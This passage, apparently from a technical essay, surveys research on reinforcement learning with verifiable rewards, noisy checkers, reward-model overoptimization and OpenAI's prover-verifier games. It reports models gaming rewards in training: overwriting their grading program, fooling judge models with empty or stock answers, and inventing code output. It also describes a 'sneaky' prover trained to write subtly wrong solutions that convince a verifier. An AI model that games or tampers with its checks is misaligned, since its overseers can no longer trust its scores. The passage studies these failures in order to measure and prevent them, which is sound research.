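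The trained models scored higher when k was small. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them on every mathematics benchmark. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. *DAPO*'s trained model had a large lead at k = 1 but also fell behind its base model as k increased. Results on programming problems followed the same pattern.

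An invented example shows how the curves can cross. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems in 5 percent of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 5 percent and its pass@128 is 99.9 percent. Training then raises the solve rate to 90 percent on 80 of the problems and lowers it to zero on the other 20. Pass@1 rises to 72 percent, while pass@128 falls to 80 percent. Yue and colleagues observed a similar shift on Minerva, where training increased both the number of problems the model solved almost every time and the number it never solved.

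On AIME, the base model solved nearly all the problems that the trained model solved. The base model also gave the trained model's answers quite high probability, though that test covered only two problems. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes existing solutions more likely and does not create new ones. Six training algorithms gave much the same result. Distillation gave a different one, as a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every k.

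None of this contradicts DeepSeek's scores, because pass@1 and pass@256 measure different things. Someone who asks a question only once benefits from a higher pass@1 even if pass@256 falls. The disagreement is over whether the training also creates abilities the base model lacked. R1-Zero's AIME score can't settle that without the base model's score over many attempts.

Any claim that a solution already "exists" in the base model must also specify the number of attempts allowed, since even random typing would eventually produce a proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this but note that their base models succeeded within 128 to 1,024 attempts, which is practical to run.

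### Gains from random and wrong rewards

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, the reward may not need to be accurate. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward rule between runs. Before training, the model scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| An answer earns a reward if | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
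|---|---|
| it is correct | 29.1 |
| it matches the original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| it contains a box for the final answer with something in it | 13.8 |

The same rewards did not produce similar gains in most other model families. Llama and OLMo models, from Meta and the Allen Institute for AI, generally stayed flat or got worse with the random and wrong rewards. Even for Qwen, most of the effect disappeared on the 2025 AIME, whose problems were newer than the model. Correct rewards did clearly better there, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

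With coin-toss rewards, positive and negative advantages cancel out on average, so a plain policy gradient would have no consistent direction. In the 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping. If the limit is 20 percent, then once a token's probability has risen by more than that since the model wrote the answer, GRPO ignores updates that would raise it further but still applies those that lower it. A rare token that goes from 5 to 7 percent is over the limit, so random rewards can then only push it down. A token that starts at 90 percent can't rise enough to reach the upper limit, but if it falls past the lower one, random rewards can only push it back up. Over many steps, this makes the model's common habits more common.

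One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math is to write Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Its solutions were right 60.9 percent of the time with code and 28.0 percent without. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of solutions with code from 65 percent to around 90 percent or more. However, this increase can't fully explain the improvement. If each kind of solution kept its original accuracy, using code on every problem would raise the score only to 60.9 percent, a gain of 11.5 points, while training with random rewards raised it by 21.4 points.

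*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable rewards, calls the cause unresolved and lists two other explanations. One is that the model had already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest of 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of each, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that only correct rewards brought steady gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. The other explanation is that stronger models benefit more, whatever their family, and that the clipping effect is too small to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2026) argues that random or wrong rewards can help even without leaked test problems.

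Part of the gain may also come from a low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* notes that a mismatch in the prompt format probably lowered the base model's measured accuracy. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar objection to several reinforcement learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues. They compare the papers' starting scores with official or standardized results for the same models, and argue that a trained model should at least beat its base model when the base model is given a few worked examples in the prompt.

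Later experiments found the effect outside Qwen. In *Mirage or Method?* (2025), random or wrong rewards helped a Llama model on two types of reasoning task, although it almost never wrote code. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 checkpoint with coin-toss rewards on prompts containing an instruction to solve a math problem, followed by random tokens instead of the problem. Accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. Neither the prompts nor the rewards contained any mathematics to learn from, so this is strong evidence that training can bring out an ability a model already has. The starting checkpoint affects the outcome, so this result is compatible with the flat OLMo results of Shao and colleagues.

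If an experiment uses only Qwen models, a higher score doesn't show that a new reward works unless the gain exceeds what a random reward achieves on the same model. Shao and colleagues retested two published methods, one that rewards agreement with the model's own majority answer and one that trains on a single example. Both worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, failed on the other models tested. *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several model families and including random or wrong rewards as controls. The advice about model families also applies to the mathematics experiments by Yue and colleagues, which used Qwen2.5 models and one Llama model.

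These results don't show that R1's training would have worked with random rewards. R1 had a different base model and did well on an exam held after its training. Clipping is also unlikely to explain its gains, because DeepSeek set the clipping parameter to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning. At that setting, a token's probability could rise elevenfold before the upper limit applied, and the lower limit never applied.

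### Replies and the evidence from 2026

One reply to Yue and colleagues is that their models trained too briefly and on problems too familiar to require anything new. The main mathematics models had trained on GSM8K and MATH. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that calls the dispute unresolved, describes the opposing view that enough training on new kinds of task can lead a model to new solutions. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger training runs would overtake the base model. But in their controlled experiment, more training of the same kind raised pass@1 on the training problems from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 steadily fell.

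Another reply is that a model can reach the right answer by a lucky guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would hit the right one within 1,024 attempts 64 percent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* therefore counts an attempt as successful only if the reasoning and the answer are both right, and argues that RLVR does improve reasoning by that standard. Yue used a different measure, so both results can be true.

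Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem and read the solutions to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, but six problems are too few to support a conclusion about hard problems. Guessing can't explain the programming results, because a guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

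*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) contradicts the claim that RLVR solves nothing new. It tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, and some of them became solvable during training. These gains didn't show in the overall pass@256 score because even more problems became unsolvable. Some of the gains could be chance. A problem with a true solve rate of one in a thousand goes unsolved in 256 attempts 77 percent of the time, so a second set of attempts by the base model would also solve a few.

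A second experiment in the same paper is more convincing. Training only on problems with no correct answer in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, while training on easier problems could only make existing solutions more frequent. This suggests that the loss Yue and colleagues measured is real but depends on the choice of training problems. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) likewise argues that a suitable sequence of problems can take a model beyond its base model's abilities.

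*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) divided 3,000 problems by how often the base model solved them, and found that GRPO was most likely to make the model lose the ability to solve hard problems that the base model solved only rarely. With few attempts per problem, training can miss the rare correct solution and reinforce something else. The paper proposes keeping the model close to its original behaviour on these problems and training normally on the rest. These losses are compatible with the gains from training on hard problems alone, since a model can lose the ability to solve some rarely solved problems while it learns to solve others.

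*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) supports Yue's side with a different kind of evidence. It examined models' internal representations of errors in arithmetic reasoning and found that RLVR changed the models' outputs without reshaping those representations. This result describes how the training works in arithmetic and doesn't rule out new solutions to harder problems, because a model can reach one by combining steps it could already perform.

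## Checked answers compared with pairwise human preferences

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on checked answers alone, but in the last round of R1's training it also used reward models, because no program can check whether a reply to a general request is helpful. A reward model learns from pairwise preferences, in which someone judges which of two answers is better. Developers can use either signal for mathematics and programming problems. Checked answers are usually more reliable, mainly because checkers tend to make fewer mistakes that a model can learn to exploit, rather than because people make more mistakes overall than programs. Exploitable mistakes do much more harm than random ones, and some checkers make as many of them as reward models do.

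### From a choice to a reward

InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is the standard example of training on preferences. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) describes three stages. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. Next, for each of about 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst; a ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons. OpenAI trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these comparisons to give any answer a single score. Finally, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write answers with high scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model.

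The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects the scores to the choices:

P(a over b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and P(a over b) is the probability that a person prefers a. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent, a lead of 1 gives 73 percent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) for each pair. This loss is 0.31 if the winner leads by 1 and 1.31 if it trails by 1.

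### What a comparison leaves out

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change the result. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and shifted the scores so that the answers the contractors wrote averaged 0. Since every comparison is between answers to the same prompt, the scores would fit the data equally well if each prompt's scores were shifted by a different amount. A score of 2 on one problem and 1 on another therefore doesn't show that the first answer is closer to being right.

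Adding the same constant to every solution's score does no harm in training, because methods such as GRPO subtract the group's average. But pairwise preferences have no score that means "wrong", which does matter. In the GSM8K problem where 16 people share 96 cookies, the correct answer is 6 each. Suppose one solution says 8 and another says 12. A person comparing them has to pick one, and the recorded preference is the same as if that solution were correct. An answer matcher gives both solutions 0.

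In a GRPO group of these two wrong solutions, the matcher produces no update. A reward model that scores them 0.51 and 0.49 produces advantages of +1 and −1, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even a tiny difference. Training then makes the more appealing solution more likely. This can help if that solution has more correct steps, since it receives partial credit, which a matcher can't give. It is harmful if the person preferred the solution for its layout or confident tone.

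### Random errors average out

Suppose a checker passes a share α of wrong answers and fails a share β of right ones, and that it makes these errors at random. A right answer earns the reward with probability 1 − β and a wrong one with probability α. If the model is right with probability p, its expected reward is

E[R] = p(1 − β) + (1 − p)α = α + (1 − α − β)p

The first α is a constant, so it doesn't affect the direction of training. The other term is the model's true success rate multiplied by 1 − α − β. As long as α + β is below 1, the expected reward rises only when the success rate rises, so the errors weaken the signal without changing its direction.

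If a checker accepts 5 percent of incorrect answers (α = 0.05) and rejects 15 percent of correct ones (β = 0.15), the expected reward is 0.05 + 0.80p, where p is the model's success rate. Average reward therefore rises 80 percent as much as it would with a perfect checker. If the success rate rises from 25 to 50 percent, for example, average reward rises from 0.25 to 0.45, a gain of 0.20 instead of 0.25. At a 25 percent success rate, the faulty checker also shrinks GRPO's average advantages in a large group, from +1.73 to +1.39 for correct answers and from −0.58 to −0.46 for incorrect ones.

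Training improves the model if the checker's two error rates, α and β, add up to less than 1, and makes it worse if they add up to more than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the reward is unrelated to correctness, as with a checker that passes 60 percent of wrong answers and 60 percent of right ones. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive these three outcomes for GRPO from J = 1 − α − β, known in statistics as Youden's index. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with artificial checking errors, the change from learning to unlearning came at J = 0, as predicted. In their theory, a positive J affects only how fast the model improves, not how good it eventually becomes, but real training runs stop before the model reaches that limit. In their experiments at J = 0.3, the final score was 16.0 when most errors were right answers marked wrong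 and 14.6 when most were wrong answers marked right, compared with 20.8 when no errors were added.

When a model is weak, wrongly passing an answer does more damage than wrongly failing one, because most of the model's answers are wrong. Suppose 5 of 100 attempts at a hard problem are right. A checker whose only error is to fail 20 percent of right answers rewards 4 right answers and no wrong ones. A checker whose only error is to pass 20 percent of wrong answers rewards 5 right answers and 19 wrong ones. J, the pass rate for right answers minus the pass rate for wrong ones, is 0.8 for both checkers, but the average gap between the advantages of right and wrong answers is 4.1 with the first and 1.9 with the second.

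Several experiments have found that training can tolerate considerable random error in the rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) flipped the rewards of randomly chosen groups of answers while training an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to write short Python programs. With up to 20 percent noise, the average score late in training stayed within 1 percentage point of the score with clean rewards. With 30 percent, it stayed within about 2 points, although the confidence intervals allow larger losses. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30 percent of rewards flipped, in an experiment cited by *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. J is still 0.4 at that noise level, so the theory predicts only slower learning.

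The same algebra applies to preferences. If a person records the wrong choice with probability e, then

P(a recorded as better) = e + (1 − 2e) · P(a is better)

and enough comparisons will recover the true preference as long as e is below one half. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, and a separate group who had not labelled any of it agreed 77.3 percent of the time. Two people choosing at random would agree 50 percent of the time. If every pair had a correct choice and each contractor missed it independently with the same probability, 72.6 percent agreement would imply an error rate of about 16 percent. The signal would then have 67 percent of its full strength, not far below the 80 percent of the faulty checker above.

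That calculation treats all disagreement as error, but some of it is a difference in taste. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI experiment, notes that its comparisons had no unambiguous right answer, especially when the two texts were similar. InstructGPT's contractors had fairly similar tastes, though. Reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by contractors whose labels they had trained on and 69.6 percent of those made by other contractors.

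A mathematical result supports the view that random noise isn't the main problem with preferences. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) model training as a search for the best of many answers using a limited number of comparisons. They prove that the achievable improvement grows with the number of comparisons in the same way whether the choices are error-free or follow the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and that the noise changes only a constant factor.

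### Optimizing against a reward model

Because people don't label every answer a model writes during training, the reward model has to extrapolate from comparisons between earlier answers, and its mistakes are systematic. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, it may reward length itself, and the model being trained can then raise its score by writing longer answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens as a language model is optimized further against a learned reward model. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the one with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred, and smaller "proxy" reward models were trained on these labels. The researchers then optimized language models against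 a proxy and tracked the gold score. They used both reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's answers have moved from what it would originally have written. The gold score followed these curves:

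Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n curve to data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons delayed or softened the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. Penalizing drift from the original model had only the same effect as stopping training earlier.

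Random labelling errors can't explain the decline, because the gold model's labels had none. Gao and colleagues also show that simple noise in the proxy's scores would have a different effect. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then the expected gold score rises by a fixed fraction of any rise in the proxy score:

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

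When the gold score and the proxy's error have equal variances, each extra proxy point brings half a gold point on average, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in their experiment mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on, where features that used to indicate quality no longer do. Their experiment leaves out another source of error, the difference between what labellers choose and what people actually want.

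Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train a language model on comparisons without building a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods also over-optimize, and that Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fits them well. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem.

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. The achievable improvement grows roughly as

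√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the training allows. Once K exceeds log M, further optimization brings no benefit and risks over-optimization. Data helps only slowly: going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M and so raises the limit by about 41 percent. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97 to 99 percent of the variation in their results.

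An exact answer matcher has no such limit because it applies the same rule to every answer. If the stored answer is 84, it rejects 83 regardless of the response's style or length.

### Two recipes that use both

DeepSeek did not use learned reward models for reasoning problems because models in training had exploited them. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* adds that retraining the reward models to keep up would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated training.

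For general requests, DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers, using preferences from DeepSeek-V3 rather than people. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order to counter a known bias toward whichever comes first. DeepSeek kept only the pairs with a clear winner and made sure that winners and losers had similar lengths overall, to counter a known bias toward longer answers. Even so, it used the preference rewards in only the last 400 of the final round's 1,700 steps, because using them for longer could lead to reward hacking.

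A language model also judges AlpacaEval 2.0, so part of R1's large gain there in the final round may come from a closer match to what such judges rate highly.

The Allen Institute for AI used the two signals in separate stages to train its Tülu 3 models. After ordinary fine-tuning, *Tulu 3* applied DPO to preference data and then RLVR to problems with checkable answers. It collected 354,192 comparisons between model-written answers as preference data. The table shows scores in percent after each stage.

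| Parameters | Benchmark | Fine-tuning | Preferences | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| 8 billion | MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 8 billion | AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| 70 billion | GSM8K | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| 70 billion | MATH | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| 70 billion | AlpacaEval 2 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| 405 billion | GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
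| 405 billion | MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| 405 billion | AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |

For the two smaller models, most of the improvement in mathematics came from preference tuning. The prompts for that stage included about 35,000 mathematics problems, so models can evidently learn a good deal of mathematics from comparisons. In the largest model, preference tuning lowered the MATH score by 3.5 points and RLVR then raised it by 7.4. The table can't show which signal is better, because RLVR always came second and had less left to improve. RLVR barely changed AlpacaEval scores, which preference tuning had raised by about 20 points. Both stages lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average on six safety tests, from 93.1 to 87.2 with preference tuning and then to 85.5 with RLVR.

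### How often checkers are wrong

Answer matchers rarely accept wrong answers but often reject correct ones. According to *Checking the Checkers*, at least 99 percent of the mathematics answers that rule-based matchers accept are correct. However, the matchers accept only 86 to 93 percent of correct mathematics answers on average, and 35 to 58 percent of correct answers to general science questions. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a matcher that does not treat "3 hours" and "180 minutes" as equal. *TinyV* (2025) examined about 226,000 answers that a matcher had rejected and found that 38.5 percent were correct. The matcher had usually rejected these because the model's answer or the stored answer contained ordinary words.

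Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested answer matchers without using a model. She rewrote 4,990 stored answers in ways that can't change their meaning, so every rejection was an error. Four widely used matchers accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of the rewrites they were supposed to handle. In the default setup of one popular library, whitespace and punctuation caused 93 percent of the failures, and a full stop at the end of an answer could be enough to cause a rejection. Two setups of that library disagreed on half of the pairs. Models don't produce all these forms equally often, so the acceptance rates don't directly show how often a model would lose rewards.

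One of the four matchers also accepted wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of one in ten thousand. When an answer was off by one, the matcher rejected it if the stored number was below 10,000 and accepted it otherwise, a pattern that an average error rate would not show.

Rejecting correct answers during training slightly lowers the trained model's accuracy. TinyV uses a small language model to recheck every answer the matcher rejects. *Checking the Checkers* reports that this raised the trained model's accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6 percent longer.

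Stored answers can be wrong too, and two papers seem to disagree about how much this matters. Both replaced correct stored answers with wrong ones that the model itself tended to give. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), most models did nearly as well with up to 30 percent wrong labels, and Qwen tolerated up to 70 percent in mathematics. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that wrong labels steadily reduced performance, and that none of five newer training algorithms did better than plain GRPO. The results are closer than the titles suggest, because the average loss in the second paper on five mathematics benchmarks was 1.5 points with 10 percent wrong labels and 9.8 points with 100 percent. Such a limited loss when every stored answer is wrong resembles the result for the Qwen model that improved with random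 rewards. Of the 46 studies in *Checking the Checkers* that train a model, 44 use Qwen, so the apparent tolerance may not carry over to other models.

Test suites tend to err in the other direction, passing incorrect programs. *Checking the Checkers* reports that when researchers gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, measured success rates fell by up to 19 to 29 percent. The gaps are larger in realistic software work. SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real bugs in open-source projects, and an automated search found fixes that passed the tests but were known to be wrong for 28.5 percent of a sample of its tasks. But when language models wrote tests to close such gaps, 61.9 percent of the new tests were defective and rejected the correct fix. Formal verification, which proves that a program meets a specification, avoids the problem of untested inputs but depends on the specification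 being right.

The same goes for theorem statements in Lean. An audit of five Lean benchmarks produced 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that no one could prove.

Judge models, which are language models used as checkers, tend to be too lenient. On MATH-500, *Checking the Checkers* cites error rates for a matcher and a judge model:

| Checker | Wrong answers passed (α) | Right answers failed (β) | J = 1 − α − β |
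|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Judge model | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |

Some judges also approve answers that contain only a punctuation mark, or only a stock phrase that introduces reasoning. On such inputs, the average rate of wrong approvals was 80.6 percent for Llama-3-70B, 66.8 percent for Qwen2.5-72B and 14.6 percent for GPT-4o. These models date from 2024, but larger judges were not reliably less likely to make this error. Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests because they make the same mistakes. A panel of nine leading models was equivalent to about two independent votes.

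### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The noise formula assumes that α stays the same throughout training, but α changes if the checker's errors depend on something the model controls. For example, a checker might accept any answer with a certain feature, which 1 percent of the model's wrong answers have at the start. α is then 0.01, and the checker looks excellent. But answers with the feature always earn the reward, while other answers earn it only when they are right. Training therefore spreads the feature until nearly every answer has it, α approaches 1, and the reward no longer depends on correctness.

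In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added errors to a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers to test how they affected learning. Random errors only delayed learning. A rule that rejected correct answers in a common format also only delayed it, because the models soon switched to another format. Rules that accepted wrong answers did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers that were close to correct, almost all the models' answers passed by about step 50, and the models stopped improving before they had learned to calculate exactly.

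Two other runs, in which the checker accepted any answer containing a particular word, had nearly the same planted error but very different results. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start of otherwise normal solutions, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. When it was "python", the model began to write code and invent the output instead of solving the problem, and accuracy fell to 0.6 percent. Clean training reached 85.6 percent. The model did not learn to use a third trigger, which worked only half the time. Egashira and colleagues conclude that a checker's error rate before training is a poor predictor of the damage it will do.

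Models also find errors that nobody planted. In the training runs that *Checking the Checkers* collects, they did so in several ways:

- They gave a judge model something it wrongly approves of. In one run, 94 percent of the answers became a bare phrase announcing a thought process. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers.
- They met the letter of the test without solving the problem. On a set of logic puzzles that asked for a general rule, trained models listed the answer for each individual case, because the checker tested only those cases.
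- They tampered with the checker. In one experiment the model could overwrite the program that graded it. By the end it did so in 99.9 percent of attempts and solved 1.2 percent of the problems.

Models do not always learn to exploit flawed tests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on ordinary programming problems with weak tests. The weak tests raised the training reward by about 8 points without changing accuracy on held-out problems, and the share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow. This is probably because each test suite missed different bugs, so the models had no single trick to learn.

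Rejecting correct answers during training can also teach a model a lasting habit when it has no other way to give the right answer. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained a model on factual questions with a judge model as the checker. The judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states. Afterwards the model refused to answer 98 percent of new questions of that kind. It could still name the capitals, since it got 94 percent right when the researchers blocked the reply "I don't know". Changing only those twelve verdicts by hand raised the refusal rate from 5 to 90 percent. Neither overall accuracy nor the overall refusal rate revealed the problem.

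Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) show in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that the rewards and answers seen during training are generally not enough to detect wrongly accepted answers, because reward can rise in the same way whether or not correctness improves. They propose auditing a sample of answers with a more trustworthy source and correcting the training accordingly.

Errors in a grading program can at least be inspected and fixed. In one set of tasks that *Checking the Checkers* describes, stricter grading scripts cut the rate of exploits from 6.5 to 0.8 percent without reducing honest success. Judge models are harder to fix. Retraining a judge on the inputs that had fooled it prevented all eight collapses seen in two sets of runs, but a fresh search found new inputs that fooled it 9 to 31 percent of the time. Like a reward model, a judge model is a learned approximation, so it can be over-optimized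 even if its verdicts are called "verifiable." Checked answers have the greatest advantage when the answer is a number that must match exactly or a proof of a carefully stated theorem. The advantage shrinks when tests are weak and largely disappears when another language model gives the verdict.

The source of a judgement matters more than whether it is a comparison or a score for a single answer. Comparisons can be as accurate as a program that matches answers against known ones if the known answers decide the winner, as they did when OpenAI trained the verifier in its prover-verifier game.

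### Requests that no checker covers

Most requests to language models have no reference answer to check a response against. Of the prompts that OpenAI's customers sent to early versions of InstructGPT, 45.6 percent were for open-ended writing and 11.2 percent for brainstorming. About 18 percent were for classification and question answering, the tasks that are easiest to mark automatically. One illustrative prompt is for a story in which a bear goes to the beach, befriends a seal and returns home. A program could check that the story mentions a bear and a seal, but not whether it is well written. DeepSeek says that it is hard to build a reliable reward for tasks such as writing, and that scaling up reinforcement learning on them remains an open problem.

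Human preferences also capture qualities that an answer checker ignores, even on problems it can grade. R1-Zero earned full rewards for solutions that switched between languages and were hard to follow. A person comparing two correct solutions can choose the clearer one.

Rubrics are an attempt to make some of this checkable. In the method *Grad2Reward* (2026) describes, a judge model decides whether an answer meets each written criterion, and the answer earns the weight of each one it meets. This breaks one vague question into several narrower ones, but the judge can still be wrong about each. *Checking the Checkers* reports that in one experiment with medical questions, when a weak judge did the grading, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't really meet grew from 39 to 65 percent during training. There was no such trend with a strong judge. Yet when other judges compared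 whole answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers for 78.4 percent of prompts. The trained model had learned to meet the rubric's criteria, which left out much of what made an answer good.

A person can compare two answers without a list of criteria, and can prefer one story to another without being able to say why. A reward model trained on these comparisons learns the preferences of the people who made them. Ouyang and colleagues say that for InstructGPT these were mostly their contractors and OpenAI's own researchers, not people in general.

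## OpenAI's prover-verifier game

Answer matchers don't measure clarity, and having people choose the clearer of two solutions takes a lot of work. A prover-verifier game trains for clarity using a weak model instead of people. The strong prover gets a higher reward for solutions that the weaker verifier accepts, which favours writing that a weak reader can follow. The same reward favours tricks that fool the verifier, and much of the game is designed to keep those tricks from being rewarded.

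### Why the order of moves matters

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) took the idea from interactive proofs in complexity theory. In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrustworthy prover tries to convince a limited but honest verifier that the answer to a question is yes. The verifier's procedure is complete if some prover can always convince the verifier when the answer is yes, and sound if no prover can convince the verifier when the answer is no.

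Both players are neural networks. The verifier earns reward for giving the right answer, while the prover earns reward for getting the verifier to say yes, even when the right answer is no. They therefore cooperate when the right answer is yes and compete when it is no.

A player moves by choosing its strategy, meaning the weights of its network. Anil and colleagues varied who moves first and when the players see the problem, which gives eight versions of the game. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither player gains by changing its own. Every equilibrium is a complete and sound procedure in only two versions. In both, the verifier moves first and sees the problem only afterwards.

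If the prover moves first, its best strategy is to send messages that carry no information about the true answer. The prover's loss is −log p, where p is the probability the verifier assigns to "yes". Suppose half of the true answers are yes. With uninformative messages, the verifier can do no better than assign "yes" a probability of 50 percent every time, and the prover's average loss is 0.69. If the messages let the verifier assign 90 percent when the answer is yes and 10 percent when it is no, the prover's average loss rises to (0.11 + 2.30) / 2 = 1.20.

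If the verifier sees the problem before choosing a strategy, it can choose "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever is right for that problem, and never learn to check anything. If both players choose their strategies at once and see the problem later, a sound procedure is an equilibrium, but there is also a useless equilibrium in which the verifier ignores the prover, and neither player can improve on it by changing strategy alone. A verifier that chooses first can avoid this by committing to a sound check, because the prover's best response is then to supply real proofs.

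Finding the verifier-first solution takes a lot of computation, so in their experiments Anil and colleagues trained the two networks in alternation and tested the result afterwards. In one task, the verifier had to determine whether a plus sign hidden in a 10-by-10 grid was blue, but it could see only part of the grid. The prover could see the whole grid and learned to send the coordinates of the blue plus if there was one, or of the most convincing patch if there wasn't. The verifier learned to look at those coordinates and base its answer on what was there.

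A verifier can become accurate during training by learning to spot a "tell", a quirk in the prover's messages that gives the answer away, so high training accuracy would not have shown that this worked. The researchers therefore froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, or optimized the messages directly. The verifier still rejected nearly all false claims, while another verifier, trained with a prover that always argued for the truth, accepted every false claim.

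### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI applied the game to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. They studied legibility, or how easily a reader can tell whether a written solution is correct, using problems from GSM8K. The prover and verifier were models of different sizes from the GPT-4 family, lightly fine-tuned on mathematical text that included human-written proofs.

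The verifier here judges a whole solution instead of answering a yes-or-no question, so the two properties change a little:

- Completeness: for every problem, the helpful prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution that any prover from the same family of models could write.

"Correct" means that the final answer matches the stored one. Neither property requires the steps to be valid.

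A single model plays both the helpful and the sneaky prover, depending on its instructions. It earns rewards for solutions that convince the verifier, which must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role. The sneaky role's instructions call for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, and describe the flawed solution as a study aid for the user.

Kirchner and colleagues added 100,000 synthetic problems to GSM8K's training set and divided the whole set into two equal halves, one for the prover and one for the verifier, so that the two never trained on the same problem. Training then ran in rounds:

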